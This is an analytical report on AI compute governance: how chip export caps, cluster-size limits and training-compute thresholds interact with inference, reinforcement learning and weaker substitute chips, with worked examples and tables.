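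Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, most simply by fine-tuning it on answers that a stronger model has written. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, cites Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text. Training on them takes little compute, and Anthropic's chips generated them.

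Reflection used a more elaborate form to merge two specialised versions of Beam into one, after fine-tuning on saved answers alone did not recover the abilities of both. The new model writes an answer, and one of the specialists calculates the probability it would have given each possible next token at each point. The trainer then moves the new model's probabilities towards the specialist's. Here too, the first two steps are inference and only the last is training.

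### How developers divide their spending

Few developers publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs for released models. When the $1.8 billion for inference is included, final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

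| Developer | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax and Z.ai totals come from the documents they published when they went public. The cost of the final runs is an estimate with wide margins of error. Excluding MiniMax's video models, for example, lowers its share to about 12%. The shares are also of spending, not computation, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do.

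Cunningham says, without giving a source, that the final run may take a fifth or less of a model's total compute, which fits these figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, after it released GPT-5.

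These splits don't show how much of the research budget went to inference. Part of it paid for generating synthetic data, but much of it went to experiments, and many experiments are small training runs. Reflection tested every change to its pretraining recipe on models with 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters before it trained Beam, which has 23.4 billion. It kept training tokens per parameter constant, so compute grew with the square of model size. One run at 6 billion took about 7% of the compute of the final run, and one at 1 billion took about 0.2%.

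Such experiments need training hardware but not a frontier-sized cluster, and each can run separately. Weaker data-centre chips could run many of them. Replacing each stronger chip would take more weaker ones than it does for inference, but the experiments would avoid the failures and delays of a million-chip run.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute for each answer. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* that a developer could typically cut training compute about tenfold, without losing performance, by using ten to a hundred times as much compute for each answer. The range was wider for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming.

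Making repeated attempts is the simplest way to do this:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^attempts

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 45 attempts give it a 90% chance of solving it at least once, but someone must be able to recognise the right answer. Scattered weak machines suit this method because each attempt is independent.

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought, which improves results as the chains get longer. This method suits weak machines less well, because each token depends on the ones before it and extra machines can't generate later tokens in advance. The extra compute can also bring modest returns. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in a lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.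 Newer models have since beaten the higher score at a small fraction of the cost, so better training replaced much of that extra inference.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on when the extra inference happens. If it happens when people use the model, the first systems to match human experts would be expensive to run, so there would be fewer copies at first. Stolen or openly published weights would matter less, because their holder would also need a lot of compute. Rules based on training compute would capture less of what a model can do.

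Ord finds the effects harder to predict if the extra inference happens inside the laboratory. A developer could let a model think for a long time, train the next version to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with that version. He suggests that, at the extreme, this could become a form of recursive self-improvement.

The figures from 2026 fit both of Ord's cases. OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve users, and Reflection used most of its reinforcement learning fleet to generate training material. The second case matters more for a cap, because that inference helps create the next model.

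### Agents that do research

AI agents that write code and run experiments shift more development work to inference. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Both companies measured their own systems, and neither figure gives the share of compute that the agents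 used.

An agent also needs hardware for its experiments. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build parts of an AI system and records how they use their GPUs. One agent kept all four of its GPUs busy for most of the pretraining task. It used them in short bursts during reinforcement learning and barely used its single GPU when it wrote the software around a model. Weaker chips could run the agents themselves, but the agents would still compete with human researchers for chips to train test models.

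### The case for pretraining

The main objection to treating this inference as a way around a chip shortage is that generating text does not by itself change a model. Improving the model also takes a strong base model and weight updates, both of which require powerful hardware.

The GRPO formula supports the first half of this objection. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. A group of 16 answers then contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and the other 85% of groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups are useful. Weak machines can compensate by generating more answers, but the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate. Prime Intellect ran into the same limit in tests before INTELLECT-2, when a smaller model hardly improved until the team removed the problems that were too hard or too easy for it.

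INTELLECT-2's results were also modest. It scored 2.2 points higher than QwQ-32B on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.1 points higher on the 2025 edition, but 1.9 points lower on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through, and expect a better base model to gain more.

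Other runs gained much more without new pretraining. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect's next model beat GLM-4.5 Air on every benchmark tried. Both models were built on the same base model, so the difference came from post-training. DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in July 2026 by post-training alone and, according to Cunningham, says it now clearly beats the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as it added reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. These are the developers' own claims, but they suggest that capability doesn't come only from pretraining. Each of these models still started from a large base model pretrained on data-centre chips.

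The second half of the objection, that updating the weights needs demanding hardware, is right about the type of hardware but overstates the amount. Cunningham's ratios of three to five Ascends per GB300 for inference and eight to ten for training give a rough idea of what Beam would have taken on Huawei's chips:

| Work | GB300s used | Ascends needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6,144 | 49,000–61,000 |
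| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 8,576 | 26,000–43,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 1,920 | 15,000–19,000 |

The whole reinforcement learning stage would need 41,000 to 62,000 Ascends, compared with 84,000 to 105,000 if all of it were as demanding as training. Only the 15,000 to 19,000 chips doing the updates would have to stay synchronised, about a third as many as in pretraining. Developers who could download a strong open base model would not need the pretraining cluster.

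Beam is small by frontier standards. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for the largest runs of late 2025. The leading American developers have not published how they split their chips between generating answers and updating weights, so the split at the frontier could differ.

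## What a cap on leading chips would limit

Weaker chips can let a developer do more training even if it uses them only for inference. In an illustrative example with round numbers, a developer has 100 leading chips, and a cap prevents it from buying more. It uses 60 to serve users and 40 to train. It can still buy 240 weaker chips. It takes nine weaker chips to match one leading chip in training and four in inference. Those ratios are the midpoints of Cunningham's estimates for Huawei's Ascends.

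If the developer trains on the weaker chips, they add the equivalent of 27 leading chips to the 40 already used for training, for a total of 67. If it serves users on the weaker chips instead, they replace the 60 leading chips that did that work. The developer can then train on all 100 leading chips, two and a half times as many as before, while users get the same number of answers.

leading chips free for training = 40 + the smaller of 60 and (weaker chips ÷ inference ratio)

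The table varies the number of weaker chips and the inference ratio, and keeps the training ratio at nine.

| Weaker chips | Inference ratio | Total for training if the weaker chips train | Leading chips training if the weaker chips serve users | Weaker chips left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 4 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 4 | 53 | 70 | 0 |
| 480 | 4 | 93 | 100 | 240 |
| 240 | 2.7 | 67 | 100 | 78 |
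| 240 | 8 | 67 | 70 | 0 |
| 240 | 12 | 67 | 60 | 0 |

Once every leading chip is being used for training, the number of leading chips limits frontier training. With 480 weaker chips, the developer has 240 left over after serving its users. It could train on these too, but they would add only the equivalent of 27 leading chips, probably in a separate cluster.

Weaker chips are better used for serving users than for training as long as the inference ratio is below the training ratio. A developer like DeepSeek, which needed 2.7 Ascends to earn as much as one Blackwell, reaches the ceiling with only 162 chips. The inference ratio is higher when users want fast answers, and at 12 to 1 the developer would do better to train on the weaker chips. The training ratio doesn't affect how many leading chips are freed by moving inference to weaker ones.

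Going from 40 training chips to 100 is a one-time gain, equal to about seven months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate of frontier training. After that, the developer's largest run can grow only with better chips, better methods or a longer run.

Few buyers could get 240 weaker chips for every 100 leading ones. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are about 25 Huawei chips for every 100 from NVIDIA. If four weaker chips replace one leading chip, those 25 would free about six leading chips. Older data-centre chips would add to the supply, but most are already in use, so one developer could use them only by taking them from someone else.

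The example also assumes that the developer can join the 60 freed chips to the other 40 in one cluster, but serving chips may be in other buildings or have slower links between servers. If the developer can't join them, its largest training run is still limited to 40 chips, and it can use the other 60 for experiments or a second run.

Separate buildings are less of an obstacle to training than they used to be. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances. They add that large companies could connect more distant sites through unused optical fibre. In tests by Charles and colleagues, merging two replicas infrequently did not reduce quality.

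### New models and more users

The usual claim implies that a cap would limit the creation of new models but not their deployment. The argument is that a service can grow rack by rack for as long as someone makes weaker chips, while a frontier training run needs all its chips at once. Once the developer in the example has moved all its users to weaker chips, it can enlarge its largest training run only by using nine weaker chips in place of each additional leading chip, in a cluster that fails more often as it grows.

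Once a cap on leading chips has been in force for some time, it would mainly limit frontier training. In the first months, though, a developer with access to weaker chips could do more training, because moving its users to those chips frees leading chips. Developers that already train on all their leading chips have none to free this way.

A cap would also limit some deployment, because the fastest services would have to stay on leading chips or get slower. It would do the least harm to services that answer at reading speed or work overnight, and more to those that sell fast responses.

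### What developers cut first

A cap might instead limit deployment first, because developers would protect training to avoid falling behind their rivals. They could manage with fewer chips for deployment by raising prices, limiting each user's requests or delaying a release until more chips arrive.

Some Chinese teams already save their NVIDIA chips for large training runs. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan because, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, the company was out of GPUs. A month later, OpenAI limited how many images people could make after its new image generator became popular.

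The same episode is also evidence against the idea, because Altman later said that OpenAI had borrowed computing power from its research division to keep up with demand for images. Inference also grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A lasting cap would also put different pressures on developers than a temporary shortage. During a shortage, a developer can turn users away for a few weeks and win them back when its new chips arrive. Under a cap, no new chips are coming, so developers have to bid against one another for the existing ones, and those with the most paying users can bid the most. A developer that turned users away to protect training would then lose part of its future chip supply.

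Weaker hardware would ease the choice. In the example, 240 weaker chips let the developer increase training without turning users away. Rationing is more likely if weaker chips are also scarce or the service depends on speed.

### Inference inside the laboratory

A cap might also slow both the creation and deployment of models, because building a model requires some inference, which competes with users for the same chips. If user demand in the example grew by half and the developer had no weaker chips, serving users would take 90 leading chips and leave 10 for everything else.

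However, generating answers is also the part of development that weaker chips do best. Suppose that ten of the developer's 40 training chips generate answers for reinforcement learning. If four weaker chips replace one leading chip, 280 weaker chips would take over this work and the serving done by the other 60 leading chips. All 100 leading chips could then update weights and run experiments, compared with 30 before. Inference during development therefore makes a cap more restrictive for a developer without weaker chips, and less restrictive for one that has plenty in its own data centre.

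### Chips just below the line

A cap might limit very little, because weaker data-centre chips can also pretrain models, at a higher cost. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best recent evidence, if the company's account is accurate. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar view about the chips that NVIDIA sold to China after the first export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) found that some chips below the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also extended the controls to less powerful chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large systems.

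Those two pieces of evidence concern very different hardware. The chips in the Bureau's finding were close to the best available, so a buyer of H800s, for example, needed few or no extra chips. Meituan, however, needed five or six domestic chips to match each H800.

The effect of a cap depends on its performance threshold and on which chips are for sale just below it. The cap will limit little if manufacturers can sell large numbers of chips with 90% of a leading chip's performance, but it will limit training a great deal if the next-best chip is nine times worse at training and its supply is small. Huawei's Ascend chips are much closer to the second case.

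### How long a run is worth running

A developer with too few chips could also train for longer, but a model that takes two years to train may be out of date when it is finished. Whether longer training makes sense therefore depends on how fast everything else is improving. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, expresses this tradeoff as a formula.

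They imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. Waiting brings better chips, better methods and a bigger budget but leaves less time to train. If all these improve at a combined rate g, then

effective compute by the deadline = e^(g × waiting time) × (time to the deadline − waiting time)

This is largest when the remaining time equals 1 ÷ g, so the longest worthwhile run is

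T = 1 ÷ (gH + gS + gI)

Here gH is the yearly growth rate of computing power per dollar, gS is that of software efficiency, and gI is that of spending. The rates are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year has a rate of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of three.

Suppose the deadline is two years away and the combined rate is 1.4. Starting now gives 2 units of effective compute, where one unit is a year of training with today's chips and methods. Waiting a year gives 4.1 units, and the maximum is 4.3, from waiting until 8.6 months are left. At a rate of 0.55, starting now still gives 2 units, but waiting a year gives only 1.7.

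The first row of the table uses the rates from the 2022 report. The second uses Epoch AI's later estimates, in which software efficiency triples and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35 times each year. That row leaves out spending growth because developers can now add new chips during a run. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Case | gH | gS | gI | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
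| 2022 estimate | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 6.5 months |
| Later estimate | 0.30 | 1.10 | Left out | 8.6 months |
| Hardware stops improving | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 10.9 months |
| Hardware stops improving and software improves half as fast | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 21.8 months |

Freezing hardware lengthens the limit on training duration by only about two months, because software is now the fastest-growing factor. A cap would lengthen the limit much more if it also slowed research into better methods. It plausibly would, since experiments need chips too, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* likewise projects that runs could last more than a year if developers expect slower progress in hardware and software, or slower growth in investment.

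The formula doesn't include chip strength, so a developer with weak chips should train for just as long as one with leading chips if both face the same rates of progress. Weak hardware becomes more useful under a cap because slower progress gives it time to catch up. The 160,000 Ascends that DeepSeek plans to install would need about 13 months to complete a frontier training run of late 2025, which 680,000 could finish in three. Thirteen months is too long at today's rates of progress, but it would be worthwhile in the last case in the table.

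Longer runs also reduce the problems of very large clusters. A run that needs 1.3 million H20s for three months would need about 180,000 for 21.8 months. Failures would then come about every ten minutes instead of every 80 seconds, and the chips would also have more time to exchange messages during each update.

This reasoning holds only if the cap slows everyone. Export controls apply to one country while developers elsewhere keep improving. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, a Chinese developer that spent 13 months matching today's largest run would finish with a run less than a fifth the size of the largest one by then. A worldwide cap would remove most of that disadvantage.

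Sevilla and colleagues assume in their model that progress is smooth and that developers buy their chips. They point out that a developer who rents does better to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. A cap would make that harder, because providers would have fewer idle chips to rent out. Real training runs have also been shorter than the formula allows, though Epoch AI found that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach the limit around 2027.

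### The interconnect rule

The American controls of October 2022 are the main example of a limit aimed at links between chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The data-rate threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions. NVIDIA could still sell the H800, which far exceeded the arithmetic threshold, because its links ran at 400 GB/s.

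This did little to stop training, as DeepSeek-V3 later showed. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from an American think tank, lists these sales as a reason the first controls missed some of their goals. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link threshold, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced. (One reply to commenters in the rule itself says that the Bureau kept it, but the revised thresholds don't include it.)

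The new rule measures a chip's total processing performance, which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have a high performance density. Density is the score divided by the chip's area. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it so that buyers couldn't replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together are as powerful. Sellers of a second group of somewhat weaker chips must notify the government first.

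NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall just outside both groups. It scores 2,368 (148 TFLOP/s × 16 bits), and the second group starts at 2,400 for chips of its density. The rule had no threshold for memory bandwidth or links between chips, so NVIDIA did not have to cut either.

The 2022 and 2023 rules had different effects because they limited different chip properties. The 2022 rule allowed a chip nearly as good as the H100 at both training and inference, while the chip allowed by the 2023 rule keeps up with the H100 only in decode. The 2023 rule therefore comes much closer to limiting the creation of models without limiting their deployment.

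Kryś and colleagues suggest that future controls could target large-scale training more precisely by also covering networking equipment inside servers, and memory bandwidth and delay. Slower links inside servers would make it harder to split large models across chips, though DeepSeek worked around a cut of more than half in link speed. A limit on memory bandwidth would suit that purpose less well because it would mostly slow decode, which is used both to serve users and to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

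The 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if they aren't designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, scores about 5,280, so it falls under the notification requirement. That score overstates the card's value for training, which is a reason to treat consumer cards separately.

### Limits on links between groups of chips

A much stricter limit on links could separate inference from training better than the 2022 rule did. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed restricting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection has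 enough bandwidth for the text of prompts and answers but too little for training gradients.

Those two needs differ enormously. Davies and colleagues calculated that 128 Blackwell-class chips could generate 1.5 million tokens per second. At about four bytes of text per token, the answers would take up only 6 MB/s. Even with several times as much text in the prompts, a connection of one gigabit per second would be enough for the whole group.

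Sending one gradient for DeepSeek-V3 over the same connection would take six hours at 32 bits per number, whereas a complete update took 20 seconds in DeepSeek's own run. The group could still train a model on its own, but only one that 128 chips can train in a reasonable time.

The limit would also restrict some kinds of inference. A provider could not read prompts on one group of chips and write answers on another, because the KV cache for a 4,000-token prompt would take over two seconds to transfer. Generating answers for reinforcement learning would also be awkward, because each new copy of DeepSeek-V3's weights, at 8 bits per parameter, would take an hour and a half to arrive. The limit would therefore slow the kind of development that weaker chips otherwise suit, but it would barely affect chatbots and coding agents.

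Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology could probably implement the limit. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and would have to keep monitoring, but they would not need to see the developer's code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related approach in which encrypted links between components limit how many accelerators a developer can connect.

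Low-communication training weakens all such limits. The methods used to train Covenant-72B cut traffic between replicas more than 4,000-fold, so a limit that blocks ordinary training by a wide margin may only slow a run designed for slow links.

People who study how to verify AI agreements disagree about how serious a problem distributed training is. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the main difficulties. They worry that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, which an agreement that exempts small data centres might miss. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for large buildings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also counts distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power.

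Kryś and colleagues are less worried about the frontier. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but not how much they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any useful method themselves. They expect such training to matter more for spreading capabilities to smaller groups, especially through post-training, which needs less communication. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building guarantees into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not prevent an agreement from governing the most powerful models, and that an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

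Much of the disagreement is about which models an agreement should cover. At the rate DeepSeek's H800s achieved, 5,000 chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is more than the training of DeepSeek-V3 and LongCat 2.0 used in total, so a rule covering models of that size would require monitoring small data centres. A frontier run of late 2025 would need about 40 sites of 5,000 chips, even if splitting it up caused no loss of efficiency. Limits aimed only at the largest models can therefore allow many more exceptions.

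### Counting chips, clusters or computation

A government or treaty could limit the number of leading chips, the size of a cluster, or the total compute of a training run. The table shows how each limit would affect the developer with 100 leading chips and 240 weaker ones. The cluster limit is assumed to be 40 leading chips.

| Limit on | Effect on training | Effect on serving users | What can still grow |
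|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leading chips | Rises from 40 chips to 100, then stops | Moves to weaker chips | Performance per chip; use of chips just below the line |
| Size of one cluster | Largest cluster stays at 40 chips; the other 60 train separately | None | Length of runs; runs spread over several clusters |
| Compute of one run | Freed chips finish a run sooner but can't make it larger | None | Post-training, if the limit leaves it out; software efficiency |

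A cap on leading chips is the only one of these that limits both training and deployment. Substitution ratios also matter most for this cap, because every weaker chip that takes over some work frees part of a leading chip. The cap could loosen over time if it counted chips without regard to performance. A developer that replaced each H100 with a Rubin would have four times the arithmetic speed with the same number of chips.

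No government has capped cluster size, but an American executive order of October 2023 set a threshold that a cap could use. According to Ansari, the order required reports on clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The next administration revoked it in January 2025. Reaching that computing threshold at FP16 would take about 100,000 H100s, 25,000 Rubins or 676,000 H20s. Meituan's cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips probably had well under a third of that computing power.

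A limit on cluster size restricts the speed of training but not the total computation. At the 39% of top speed that DeepSeek achieved, a cluster at the American threshold would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. In 8.6 months it would do 9 × 10²⁶, more than the largest runs of late 2025. The limit would therefore become less effective if slower progress made longer runs worthwhile, unless it also restricted their length.

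Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than that, and Cunningham's estimate for LongCat 2.0 is almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold doesn't forbid larger training runs, but a cap could also be based on training compute.

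Under a cap on training compute, a developer that moved its users to weaker chips would gain only a faster training run. The cap would count an operation the same on an H20 as on a Rubin, so the substitution ratio would no longer affect the size of the largest model. Deployment could still grow on any hardware. The cap would separate creating models from deploying them most cleanly if pretraining were the only way to improve a model.

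A cap would be weakest at limiting the work that happens after pretraining. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the compute behind the answers a model generates for reinforcement learning, the synthetic data another model writes, and any model used for distillation. If they counted only weight updates, a developer could spend most of its chips on inference without that use counting toward the cap. Reflection used most of its chips for inference during reinforcement learning.

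Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency triples every year. If that continues, 10²⁵ FLOP will do as much in two years as 9 × 10²⁵ does now. Ansari notes that training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. He cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. The rules he reviewed rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to check them. A cap on chips has a practical advantage, because inspectors can count chips more easily than past computation.
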